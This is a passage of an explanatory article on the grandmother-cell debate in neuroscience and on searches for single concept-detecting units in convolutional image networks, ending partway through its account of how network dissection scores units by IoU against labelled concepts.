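# Network dissection and the search for grandmother cells in convolutional networks

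## What is a grandmother cell, and what would count as one in an artificial network?

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one specific, complex and meaningful thing, such as a person's own grandmother. Neuroscientists have debated the idea since the late 1960s, and most have rejected it. They think the brain represents a grandmother by a pattern of activity across many neurons, each of which also helps to represent other things. Researchers now have the same debate about artificial neural networks, particularly the convolutional networks that classify photographs. Such a network contains thousands of simple computing elements, called units, and some of them respond strongly to lamps or dog faces although nobody programmed them to. The best-known method for finding these units is network dissection, which compares every unit in a layer with a list of labelled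 visual concepts. Whether any of them counts as a grandmother cell depends on the definition, which specialists dispute.

### Origins of the idea

Jerry Lettvin coined the term "grandmother cell" around 1969, in a course he taught at MIT. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) reprints the story he told. A neurosurgeon, Akakhi Akakhievitch, locates some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether she appears in a photograph, in a caricature or upside down. He then destroys all of them in the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel. Portnoy wakes up remembering the blintzes he ate every Thursday but not who cooked them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells.

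Retellings of Lettvin's joke tend to omit two details. The surgeon finds thousands of mother cells, so the idea never required one irreplaceable neuron per person; as Gross notes, losing a grandmother cell or two might do the brain no harm. The surgeon's proof is also an ablation, in which he removes the cells and looks at what has gone.

Lettvin did not know that the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same thing in 1967, under the name "gnostic" neurons. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had shown that cells further along the visual pathway respond to more complex patterns and depend less on a pattern's exact position on the retina. Konorski extended this progression to single neurons for faces, hands, places and emotional expressions. He grouped these neurons into fields and predicted that damage to a field would destroy recognition of one category. Gross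 and his colleagues soon afterwards found neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex that fired selectively to hands and faces, and Konorski saw them as confirmation. Gross was more cautious, because even the most selective face cells usually fire, if more weakly, to a variety of faces, which suggested to him that they work as an ensemble.

The idea of an ensemble, or population, code is older than Lettvin's joke. In 1940 the physiologist Charles Sherrington rejected a single "pontifical" cell at the top of the brain in favour of a "million-fold democracy". In a population code, one neuron might respond to a grandmother's wrinkles, another to white hair and a third to several different old women, and only the combination identifies her. In 1972 Horace Barlow suggested a position in between, with each percept represented by a small number of "cardinal" cells, since cardinals are lower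 in rank than popes and more numerous.

A localised code, with one unit per concept, is easy to read but uses up units quickly. Ten on-off units can represent only ten concepts this way. If patterns across the same ten units represent the concepts instead, 1,024 patterns are available. But nobody can read such a code from one unit alone, and two patterns active at once may blend into something ambiguous.

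### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

For three decades the strongest evidence came from monkeys. Then Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, reported recordings from eight people with epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began, which let the researchers record from neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. The researchers identified the pictures that had made a cell fire and, in a later session, showed three to eight different views of each person or thing in those pictures.

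One patient had a hippocampal neuron that fired at all seven photographs showing the actress Jennifer Aniston alone. It hardly fired at the other 80 pictures in the session, some of which showed her with Brad Pitt. In another patient, a neuron fired at photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, and her written name. A face and a string of letters share no useful visual feature, so the neuron must have been responding to the person.

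The electrodes picked up 993 signals, 343 from single neurons and 650 from small groups of neurons whose signals the researchers could not separate. The researchers counted a response only if firing rose more than five standard deviations above the resting level, and 132 of the signals met that standard for at least one picture. Of these, 51 responded consistently to different views of the same person, building, animal or object, and eight of the 51 did so for two different people or things.

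Science writers soon connected these neurons with grandmother cells, as Barwich (2019) recounts in *The Value of Failure in Science*. Quian Quiroga and colleagues had declined to. Some of their cells responded to more than one individual, and in half an hour they could try only a tiny fraction of what a person is able to recognise. Their remaining reason is the cleverest: they had found the cells' triggers too easily. Suppose that each neuron responded to exactly one of 20,000 familiar things. A set of 94 pictures would then include the right one for about one neuron in 200, which makes five of the 993 recordings, and the researchers got 132. The comparison is rough, since many recordings mixed several neurons and the pictures favoured subjects the patients knew well, but the gap is wide. (The next day the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.)

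Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) turned this reasoning into an estimate in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*. Let *a* be the fraction of all known things to which a neuron responds. A true grandmother cell in a brain that knows *U* things has *a* = 1/*U*. If every value of *a* is equally likely beforehand, and the neuron then responds to *r* out of *S* pictures, the probability of each value becomes proportional to *a*^*r* (1 − *a*)^(*S* − *r*). For a neuron that responded to one picture in 100, this curve peaks at 1 percent, or 200 out of 20,000 known things. So a neuron that responds to only one picture in a session of 100 may still have many other triggers.

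Waydo and colleagues improved on the single-cell calculation by pooling all the neurons in a session, including silent ones. Over 34 sessions and 1,425 recorded signals, their average estimate of *a* was 0.54 percent. An adult may recognise between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, so at that rate each neuron would respond to about 50 to 150 of them. A typical object would activate about five million of the region's roughly one billion neurons.

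The figure of 50 to 150 has long been cited, but the evidence for it is weak. It multiplies an uncertain fraction by an uncertain number of recognizable objects, and nobody in these experiments saw one neuron respond to 50 people. Waydo and colleagues acknowledged that the true fraction could be lower, because electrodes miss neurons that stay silent and familiar pictures provoke more responses than unfamiliar ones. They also allowed that the cells might signal how familiar or recent a thing is, in which case a neuron might respond to only one or a few of the perhaps hundreds of things that the memory system is tracking at the time.

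### What the two sides meant by the term

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, reopened the debate in 2009 with an article that defended grandmother cells as biologically plausible. Two critical replies appeared in 2010, and he answered them. Much of the exchange concerned what the hypothesis means.

Bowers treats the grandmother cell as a hypothesis about familiar categories, such as well-known people, objects and words. On this hypothesis, a grandmother cell responds most strongly to one such category, though it may respond more weakly to similar things, and the brain identifies the category when the cell's firing passes a threshold. In a later blog post, *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers complains that critics keep refuting a different hypothesis. His example is an experiment by Le Chang and Doris Tsao, who found that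 a pattern of activity across about 200 monkey neurons encoded human faces and took this as evidence against grandmother cells. The monkeys had never met these people, and according to Bowers, no one had ever proposed that single neurons encode strangers. Bowers, Martin and Gale make the same complaint in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*.

This definition weakens the argument against grandmother cells based on a cell having 50 to 150 triggers, because a cell can respond to many things and still code for one. For example, the Spatial Coding Model, a computer model of reading, has a dedicated unit for each of about 30,000 words. These units are localised by design, yet each responds to around 50 words.

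Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, instead define a localised code as a one-to-one relation between units and things, and a distributed code as a many-to-many relation. The same units can therefore be localised for one kind of thing and distributed for another. In an older model of reading that McClelland helped to build, a layer of letter units is localised with respect to letters but distributed with respect to words, since each word activates several letter units and each letter unit serves many words. Plaut and McClelland also distinguish activity from knowledge. Many units may become active for the word "time" while the model's knowledge that "time" is a word is stored in the connections of a single unit, so that removing this unit removes the word from the model. They suspect that Bowers's "codes for" refers to knowledge, and recordings of activity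 cannot establish where knowledge is stored.

They also doubt that a neuron could stand for "one thing" at all. Their examples include the tulips in a vase on McClelland's dining table and a piece of toast that Bowers presumably ate one morning. Nobody has a neuron for that particular piece of toast. A neuron for toast in general would miss differences in bread, browning or butter that sometimes matter, and a neuron for any narrower category would still miss some of them. Bowers replied that a brain needs a unit for one particular tulip only if its owner can tell that tulip from the others. Otherwise a general tulip unit is enough, and active neurons at lower levels of the visual system can supply the detail. This answers the objection about numbers, but Bowers thereby concedes that the full perception of a tulip is distributed and that the single unit only identifies it.

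Plaut and McClelland pointed out that, to establish from recordings that a neuron responds to only one thing, an experimenter would have to test it on all possible things. They also rejected Bowers's suggestion that the 50 to 150 stimuli might all be the same person. If a cell that responds to 0.2 percent of things responded to just one thing, there would be only 500 things to know, which is far too few.

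Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, would rather replace the categories with a measure of sparseness, such as Waydo's *a*. They think grandmother cells, localised codes and distributed codes lie on one continuum, which such a measure describes better. They expect the brain to use distributed codes in early sensory areas and sparser ones higher up. The psychologist Mike Page disagrees, and wanted a definition that would make the term "semi-localist" meaningless. In *Localist models in psychology*, he calls a model localist if, for every familiar item of a given type, at least one unit responds maximally to that item.

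*Grandmother cells and the distinction between local and distributed representation* (Coltheart, 2017) distinguishes grandmother cells from gnostic units. A grandmother cell responds to one individual, such as one's own grandmother or one's own car, while a cell that responds to all cars is a gnostic unit. Both are local representations. By this standard, researchers searching image-recognition networks have been looking for gnostic units, because they use categories such as "lamp". They still call these units grandmother cells, in Bowers's broader sense of the term.

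### How a convolutional network works

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. AlexNet, a 2012 network that appears in much of the research on single units, takes in 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. Its first layer has 96 filters, each a small grid of weights 11 pixels by 11. The network lays a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative.

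A toy three-by-three filter has weights of −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. Over a patch of even brightness, the products of the weights and pixel values cancel, and the sum is 0. Over a patch with 0 in its left column and 9 in its right, the sum is 27. The filter responds to vertical edges that are bright on the right.

AlexNet repeats this sum every four pixels until the filter has covered the whole image. The results form a new grid, the activation map, which has high values wherever the image contains the filter's pattern. Researchers usually count a filter and its map as one unit. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compare this unit to a set of cells in the visual cortex that all respond to lines of the same orientation, each at a different place on the retina.

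The second layer applies its filters to the maps of the first, so its units can respond to combinations of edges and colours, and later layers combine those further. After some layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of a map, which makes the exact position of a pattern matter less. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, and the last of them, conv5, has 256 units. Two fully connected layers follow, fc6 and fc7, with 4,096 units each. Each unit in these layers takes a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer and produces one number per image instead of a map.

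The output layer, fc8, has 1,000 units, one for each category in ImageNet, the collection of over a million labelled photographs AlexNet learned from. The softmax function converts the units' values into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each value and dividing each result by their sum. In training, the target for a photograph of a tiger shark is a list with a 1 in the tiger-shark position and a 0 in the 999 others. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts every weight in the network to bring the output closer to such targets.

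The output layer is localised by design, so finding a tiger-shark unit there is not a discovery. The hidden units, which lie between the input and the output, have no targets of their own. Finding some that each stand for one concept would be a discovery, because training shapes them only through their effect on the output, and the network could solve the task with any mixture of patterns.

### Why a network allows a better test

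In an artificial network, an experimenter can record every unit's response to every image, set one unit's output to zero, see what the network gets wrong, and then restore the unit. Quian Quiroga and colleagues had half an hour and about 89 pictures to test each set of neurons. Gale and colleagues put about 1.3 million photographs through AlexNet and recorded how hidden units responded to the 721,536 that the network classified correctly. They sampled the units only because time was limited, recording 233 of the 256 in conv5 and more than half of those in fc6 and fc7.

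Artificial networks also remove one ambiguity in the dispute over brains. Bowers's hypothesis concerns familiar categories, and researchers studying a patient have to guess or ask which categories are familiar. For a trained network, the training labels list them. Plaut and McClelland's objection still applies, because ImageNet's million photographs of 1,000 categories leave out most of the visible world. A unit that seems to respond to only one category in ImageNet may also respond to something ImageNet lacks.

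### Four criteria

With data this complete, vagueness about definitions becomes the main obstacle. Claims that a hidden unit stands for a concept, say lamps, may involve any of four requirements:

1. The unit responds to nearly all lamps.
2. It responds to little else.
3. The network relies on the unit to recognise lamps.
4. The unit's own axis matters: the unit matches lamps better than an arbitrary mixture of units from the same layer would.

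A unit can respond to little except lamps and still miss most lamps. If it fires for 50 of 1,000 lamp photographs and for no other image, it misses 95 percent of the lamps, but anyone who looks only at its strongest responses will take it for an excellent lamp detector. The opposite failure is easier to miss. If a unit fires for 900 of the 1,000 lamps and for just 1 percent of the other 999,000 images in a set of a million, it fires for 9,990 images without lamps, and only about one in twelve of its responses is to a lamp. Gale and colleagues rule out both failures with a strict definition, under which a unit is localised for a category if its response to every member exceeds its response to every non-member. Bowers and others have reported units that meet this definition in recurrent networks, a different design that processes items in sequence.

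Lettvin's surgeon tested for reliance. Thomas and French, in *Grandmother cells: much ado about nothing* (2016), argue that grandmother cells lack causal efficacy, partly because they found no reported case of a patient who lost the ability to recognise one single, highly familiar object. The argument has some force, but redundancy weakens it. If thousands of scattered cells do the same job, an injury will seldom remove them all and spare everything else. Likewise, removing one lamp unit from a network may change nothing because other units duplicate it. Even when removing a unit does impair recognition, this doesn't prove that the unit stands for the lost concept. Plaut and McClelland observe that the retina is necessary for recognising an object, yet no one thinks object knowledge is there.

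The requirement about axes is more abstract. At each position in the image, a layer of 256 units yields 256 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Rotating the axes gives every point new coordinates but preserves all distances and angles between points. If *h* is the list of activations and *Q* the rotation, a later unit that computed the weighted sum *w*·*h* can get the same result from (*Qw*)·(*Qh*). The layer as a whole can therefore separate lamps from everything else even if no single unit does. If randomly chosen directions in the space match lamps as well as the units do, then a "lamp unit" is just one of many directions that match lamps, and its match reflects the geometry of the layer. There is some reason to expect the units to match better than random directions, since the network sets negative sums to zero separately for each unit and rotating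 the axes would change the result, but this has to be tested.

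## What did the first searches in image-recognition networks find?

Between 2011 and 2016, several groups searched trained vision networks for units that stand for a face, a cat or a lamp. They found widely different numbers of these units, partly because they trained different networks and partly because they used different criteria for counting a unit.

### The cat neuron

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) ran the most famous of these searches. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, they asked whether a non-convolutional network could develop a face-detecting neuron from unlabelled pictures. They had grandmother cells in mind. If such a neuron could develop without labels, a baby might learn to group faces together just by seeing many of them.

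The network was an autoencoder trained on 10 million frames, each from a different YouTube video. Training adjusted its weights until it could reconstruct each picture from its own internal code, and a penalty in the training objective kept most of that code close to zero. The network had nine layers and a billion weights, and training took three days on 1,000 machines. Each neuron took its input from a small region of the layer below, so it covered one fixed part of the picture. This is also true of convolutional networks, but in this network neurons at different positions did not share weights.

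To find a face neuron, Le and colleagues assembled 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 showed faces and the rest showed random objects from ImageNet. For each neuron, they placed 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation, counted an image as a face if it pushed the activation above the threshold, and kept the threshold that classified the most images correctly. The "face neuron" was the neuron with the highest accuracy. They did the same for human bodies and for cat faces, with the cat test using 10,000 cat pictures among 28,409 images.

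| Method | Faces | Cat faces | Human bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "no" every time | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best neuron in the same network before training | 67.0% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Best of 100,000 simple linear filters | 74.0% | 67.8% | 68.1% |
| Best neuron after training | 81.7% | 74.8% | 76.7% |

The well-known cat neuron misclassified a quarter of its test images. It made about 7,200 errors, compared with the 10,000 that always answering "no" would have produced. It was still far from being a cell that responds to cats and nothing else.

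Le and colleagues picked the best neuron and threshold on the same images they used to report its accuracy, which biases the result upward. But when they searched the untrained network in the same way, its best cat neuron reached only 66.0 percent, so this selection cannot explain most of the gain. The face neuron's selectivity depended on faces being in the training set. When the researchers removed the frames in which face-detection software found a face and trained the network again, the best face neuron's accuracy fell from 81.7 to 72.5 percent, slightly below that of the best linear filter.

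### Scoring every filter on every class

By 2013, AlexNet had made convolutional networks the standard tool for recognising objects. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, treated single units in the last convolutional layer of one as if each were an object detector. They ran about 10 million image regions through the network, sorted the regions by one unit's activation and displayed the top 16. For some units, the top regions all showed people or all showed text. One unit responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots. They thought the layer combined a few units tuned to classes with a distributed code for shape, texture, colour and material, but they showed only a small selection of units and did not measure what proportion were tuned to classes.

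In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) asked whether convolutional networks contain grandmother cells. They objected to judging a filter by the images that activate it most, because ten top images of cats don't show how the filter responds to all other cats. They required a grandmother cell for cats to fire strongly at every cat and at nothing else. Such a filter has high precision (most of the images that activate it above a threshold are cats) and high recall (most cats activate it above that threshold).

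Average precision combines the two in one number. To compute it in its simplest form, one ranks all the images by the filter's activation, notes at each cat what fraction of the images so far have been cats, and averages these fractions. Suppose ten images include three cats, and the filter ranks the cats first, second and sixth. The fractions are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/6, and their average is 0.83. A filter scores 1 only if it ranks every cat above every image without a cat, which is the strict definition of a localised unit that Gale and colleagues later applied.

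Agrawal and colleagues scored all 256 filters in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer this way, reducing each activation map to its highest value. The test images were objects cut out of photographs in PASCAL, a collection with 20 labelled classes. They found filters resembling grandmother cells for only a few classes, including bicycles, people, cars and cats. For most classes, even the best filters lost precision quickly, with many wrong images following the first correct ones in the ranking.

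Even the successes need qualification. With only 20 classes, a filter that responded to both cats and foxes would pass as a cat filter. Average precision also favors common classes, because a random ranking scores about the class's share of the images.

Agrawal and colleagues next counted how many filters each class needed. For each class, they trained a linear classifier, which multiplies each of the 256 filter responses by a weight and adds up the products. They ranked the filters by the size of their weights and trained new classifiers on only the top filter, then the top two, three, five, ten and so on. The table shows how many filters were needed to reach 50 and 90 percent of the whole layer's performance for eight of the 20 classes, in the network trained on ImageNet alone.

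| Class | Filters for 50% | Filters for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Aeroplane | 15 | 40 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

Twelve of the 20 classes needed 40 or more filters to reach 90 percent. These counts may be too high, since the filters with the largest weights are not necessarily the smallest set that would reach 90 percent. But that alone can't explain the difference between the counts for people and sofas, and even the class for people needed 15 filters.

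Single units did better further up the network. In fc7, the last hidden layer, one unit was enough to reach half of the full performance for seven of the 20 classes. After the researchers trained the network further on PASCAL, this was true for 18 classes. This is less impressive than it sounds because fc7 feeds directly into the localised output layer. Reaching 90 percent of the full performance still took between 2 and 40 units, depending on the class.

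They concluded that the network has a small number of features resembling grandmother cells and that most of its code is distributed. Their counts of filters per class are much better evidence of a distributed code than their weakest argument, which is that the lists of the 50 most useful filters for each class overlapped little. If anything, small overlap is evidence against a distributed code, since each unit in such a code takes part in many concepts. Some overlap was also unavoidable, because 20 lists of 50 have 1,000 places, so each of the 256 filters had to appear on about four lists on average.

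### Object detectors in networks trained on scenes

A few months later, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues at MIT reported far more detectors in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014). They studied a network with AlexNet's architecture, trained on 2.4 million photographs from a collection called Places. Each photograph had one of 205 labels for the whole scene, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery", and no labels for objects in it, such as beds or paintings. They compared this network with one of the same architecture trained on ImageNet's objects.

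The result was surprising because the scene network was trained without object labels. A network trained on ImageNet may develop a dog unit simply because training requires some of its output units to stand for breeds of dog. A scene network has no output unit for lamps, and it could have distinguished bedrooms from kitchens by texture or overall layout, both of which earlier scene-recognition methods had used.

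The researchers saw the first sign that objects mattered to the network when they erased them from photographs. They used photographs that the network classified correctly and in which people had outlined every object. They repeatedly deleted the object whose removal least lowered the score for the correct scene, and stopped when the network got the scene wrong. The bed remained in 87 percent of bedrooms, while the walls remained in only 28 percent. The network therefore relied on beds, but the result would have been the same if many units together represented beds, rather than a single one.

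Zhou and colleagues first worked out which part of an image activates each unit. They covered an image with a small patch at about 5,000 different positions and recorded how much the unit's activation changed each time. In the last convolutional layer, the region that affected a unit averaged 72 pixels across, although the unit was connected to a region 195 pixels across. They then took the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly, cut out the regions responsible and showed them to paid workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers wrote down the theme the regions shared, marked any that did not fit, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, from simple colours up to whole scenes. Each set also included three images that clearly did not belong, to catch careless answers.

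A unit's precision was the percentage of its images that fitted the theme. If 50 of the 60 images showed lamps, the precision was 83 percent. When analyzing what units respond to, the researchers kept only those with precision above 75 percent, and later writers have treated this cut-off as the definition of an object detector. About 60 percent of the units in each layer passed. A unit could pass with a theme that was not an object, such as "blue" or "vertical lines", and such themes were common in the early layers.

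In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. The ImageNet network had 15 units for dogs and several more for parts of dogs, but it had fewer object units overall than the scene network, even though its training labels were objects.

Zhou and colleagues also asked why units detected these objects and not others. Using 8,220 scene photographs with every object labelled, they found that the number of units for each object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appeared, and 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it was the most informative object. This partly explains which objects the network learned to detect. A "bedroom" label is very nearly a label for "contains a bed", so the network had been learning about beds indirectly from the scene labels.

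Although all six lamp units shared a label, each responded to a particular type of lamp. The people units likewise specialised in people at different sizes or doing different things. None of the six lamp units therefore meets the first of the four criteria, responding to nearly all lamps, even if its precision is high, although the six together might.

Differences in the difficulty of the tests also help explain why one group counted 141 object units while Agrawal and colleagues found good single filters for only a few classes, though the networks and images differed too. Agrawal and colleagues used a harder test, in which they fixed 20 classes in advance and scored each filter on its whole ranking of images. In the other study, Mechanical Turk workers saw only the top 60 images for each unit and could then choose any word to describe them.

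The last large search before network dissection looked for parts of objects, such as wheels and heads, and its results were closer to those of Agrawal and colleagues. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) deliberately made the test easy by combining several filters into one detector and training a correction that moved and resized each detection to fit the part. Even so, only 34 of 105 labelled parts had a detector that worked. The researchers also asked people to judge each filter by the ten images in each object class that activated it most strongly. On average, 7 percent of the filters matched a part of a given class, about 10 percent matched something else, such as a colour, and most matched nothing consistently.

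Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues plausibly explain why earlier researchers were more optimistic. For each class, about nine filters accounted for most of the network's ability to recognise it, and 40 percent of those filters matched an object part. Anyone who started with the most useful filters would therefore have found many meaningful ones.

### What human raters and top images leave open

Naming units by hand is slow. The convolutional layers of AlexNet have 1,376 units, so at 60 images per unit, a single rater would have to judge 82,560 images to cover one network. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, gave this as a reason for automating the naming, since newer networks were much larger. They also had new raters check the human descriptions of the scene network's units. In the last convolutional layer, the raters accepted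 the descriptions of 194 of the 256 units, and 114 of these were object units. The earlier study's figures imply 141 object units. The count depends so much on the procedure that it is a poor basis for comparing networks, although neither figure is wrong.

None of these searches compared single units with random mixtures of units, although Christian Szegedy and colleagues had claimed in 2013 that the mixtures were just as interpretable. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) later tested that claim.

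Relying on top images is a deeper problem than cost. Sixty images out of 200,000, roughly the number that Zhou and Khosla's group used to map the units' regions, are 0.03 percent of the total. The unit may respond to thousands of others at moderate strength, and those responses may matter a great deal. Agrawal and colleagues replaced every positive activation in fc7 with a 1 and trained classifiers on the result. Average precision over the 20 PASCAL classes fell only from 74.1 to 73.7 percent. For that task, almost all the useful information was in which units were active, and how strongly they were active hardly mattered. A search restricted to the strongest responses therefore ignores most of what a later layer could use. (Gale and colleagues have since criticised the precision criterion with measures from signal detection.)

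A unit's top images also cannot show that a name is too broad. If all 60 show dogs, "dog" and "animal" both fit, and only the unit's response to other animals could show which name is better. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) introduces two sanity checks for methods of scoring such names, one with missing labels and one with extra labels, and finds that methods that use only the highly activating images fail them.

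Both problems remain. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate that having three people check one description of one unit against a full set of test images would cost about $600. They reduced this to 72 cents by choosing 90 images on which the unit was active and a second model expected the concept, then correcting statistically for the bias in that selection. They used this method to test short descriptions that five automatic methods had written for 200 units in two newer networks. For the best of the five, the average correlation between the presence of the named concept and the unit's activation was 0.21 in one network and 0.24 in the other. Raters' mistakes probably lowered these figures somewhat. Still, a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in a unit's activation, so even a good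 short description leaves out most of the unit's behaviour.

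## How does network dissection decide that a unit detects a concept?

The earlier searches relied either on people to name each unit or on a short list of classes. Bau and colleagues instead measured how well each unit's activation map overlaps with the image regions people have outlined for a concept. If a unit stands for lamps, its map should be high where lamps are outlined and low elsewhere. Network dissection scores this overlap for every unit in a layer and every concept on a long list, and names each unit after the concept it overlaps best.

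### The labelled images

The list of concepts comes from Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing image collections. Broden has 1,197 concepts in six categories. Objects, parts and materials have labels for individual pixels. Scene and texture labels, such as "street" or "striped", apply to the whole image. A program gave each pixel one of eleven colour names.

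| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

(The six counts add up to 1,376, presumably because some words occur in more than one category.)

A pixel in Broden can have several labels. One marked "left front cat leg" in a source collection gets the labels "cat", "leg" and, if the cat is black, "black". The researchers merged synonyms, ignored positional words such as "left" and "top", excluded 29 overly general words (such as "machine" for a car) and kept only labels with at least ten images.

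Network dissection can only give a unit a name from Broden's list of concepts. A unit that responds perfectly to a concept missing from the list gets a low score or the name of something similar, a limit that Bau and colleagues acknowledged.

### From activation map to score

The researchers run every Broden image through the network and save each unit's activation maps. The network needs no further training.

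Network dissection then sets a threshold for each unit. With about 60,000 images and a map of 13 by 13 values, as in AlexNet's conv5, a unit produces about 10 million values. The threshold *T* is set so that only 0.5 percent of them, about 50,000, exceed it. As a formula, P(*a* > *T*) = 0.005, where *a* is the unit's activation at a random position in a random image. Each unit needs its own threshold because one unit's activations might reach 5 and another's 500. As a side effect, every unit counts as active on the same small share of the dataset, whether it responds to something common or something rare.

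The map is much coarser than the labels, so network dissection enlarges it to the size of the labelled image. Each value goes at the centre of the image patch that produced it, and weighted averages of the nearest values fill the gaps. Halfway between a 2 and a 6, for example, the enlarged map has a 4. The pixels that reach the threshold form the unit's mask, *M*. One value in a 13-by-13 map corresponds to a block about 17 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, so masks tend to be blobs. They fit thin objects such as lamp posts poorly, even if the unit responds to every one.

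The labelled pixels form the concept's mask, *L*. The score of unit *k* for concept *c* is the intersection over union of the two masks:

IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∩ *L*꜀(*x*)| / Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∪ *L*꜀(*x*)|

The numerator counts the pixels that are in both masks, and the denominator counts the pixels that are in at least one. Network dissection sums both counts over the images *x* before dividing, so the result can differ from the average of the single-image scores. Suppose the two masks together cover 100 pixels in one image and share 90 of them, but cover 900 pixels in another image and share none. The average of the two scores would be 0.45, but the pooled IoU is 90/1,000, or 0.09.

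The sums exclude images that have no label in the concept's category. A photograph from the texture collection may show a dog that nobody outlined, and including it would penalise a dog unit for a correct response.

Dividing by the union penalises names that are too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* illustrates this with six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that responds only to the dogs and the cat. When IoU is calculated over whole pictures instead of pixels, "pet" scores 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33.

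A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeds 0.04. If it passes for several concepts, it keeps only the label with the highest IoU. A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector. A layer with six lamp units, two wheel units and one sky unit has nine detectors but only three unique detectors.

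The 0.04 cut-off is a convention. Bau and colleagues reported that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but left the ranking of networks stable. Detector counts are therefore enough for comparing networks, which was their purpose, but the count for a single layer means little on its own.

### How much overlap is 0.04?

In an invented example with a million pixels, a unit is active on 5,000 (0.5 percent) and lamps cover 20,000 (2 percent).

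| Case | Pixels in both masks | Pixels in either mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The masks are independent | 100 | 24,900 | 0.004 |
| The unit just reaches the cut-off | 962 | 24,038 | 0.04 |
| Every active pixel is on a lamp | 5,000 | 20,000 | 0.25 |

At the cut-off, about 19 percent of the unit's active area lies on lamps, and it covers about 5 percent of the lamp area. This overlap is nearly ten times what independent masks would produce, so the unit carries information about lamps. In network dissection, "detector" means that a unit and a concept overlap well beyond chance, even if the unit misses most of the concept and is mostly active elsewhere.

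The highest possible score in this example is 0.25, because the unit is active on only a quarter as many pixels as there are lamp pixels. In general, if a unit is active on a share *a* of the pixels and a concept covers a larger share *c*, the IoU cannot exceed *a*/*c*. For a concept that covers 10 percent of the pixels, the limit is 0.05, and above 12.5 percent no unit can pass at all. A low IoU may therefore reflect the size of the concept and not a poor match. (These limits shift somewhat in practice, since a unit may be active on more or less than 0.5 percent of the images that count for a given category.)

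Good units score well above the cut-off but far below 1. Bau and colleagues' project page shows 30 units chosen as examples of detectors for houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes, with IoU scores from 0.058 to 0.293.

### The best of 1,197 labels

Keeping only the best label makes it easier for a meaningless unit to pass. If the unit's mask and the concept's mask are independent, their expected IoU is at most 0.005, the share of locations where the unit is active, however large the concept is. But actual scores vary around the expected value, especially for rare concepts. The average scene label has only 38 images, so a few accidental matches can raise its score a lot.

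Suppose a meaningless unit had a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring at least 0.04 on any particular label. If the 1,197 labels were independent, its chance of reaching 0.04 on at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹¹⁹⁷, or about 70 percent. The 1 in 1,000 figure is only illustrative, and real labels are not independent, since pillows and beds, for example, often appear together. Still, the highest of many noisy scores will on average overstate the true match. A fair comparison therefore has to use the highest score of each meaningless unit across all 1,197 labels too, which is one reason for testing rotated and untrained networks.

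Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived a bound on this error. They treat the test images as a random sample and ask how far a measured score may lie from the score on all possible images. For IoU with *C* candidate labels, the margin that holds for all the labels at once with probability 1 − δ is

√( ln(2*C*/δ) / 2*n* )

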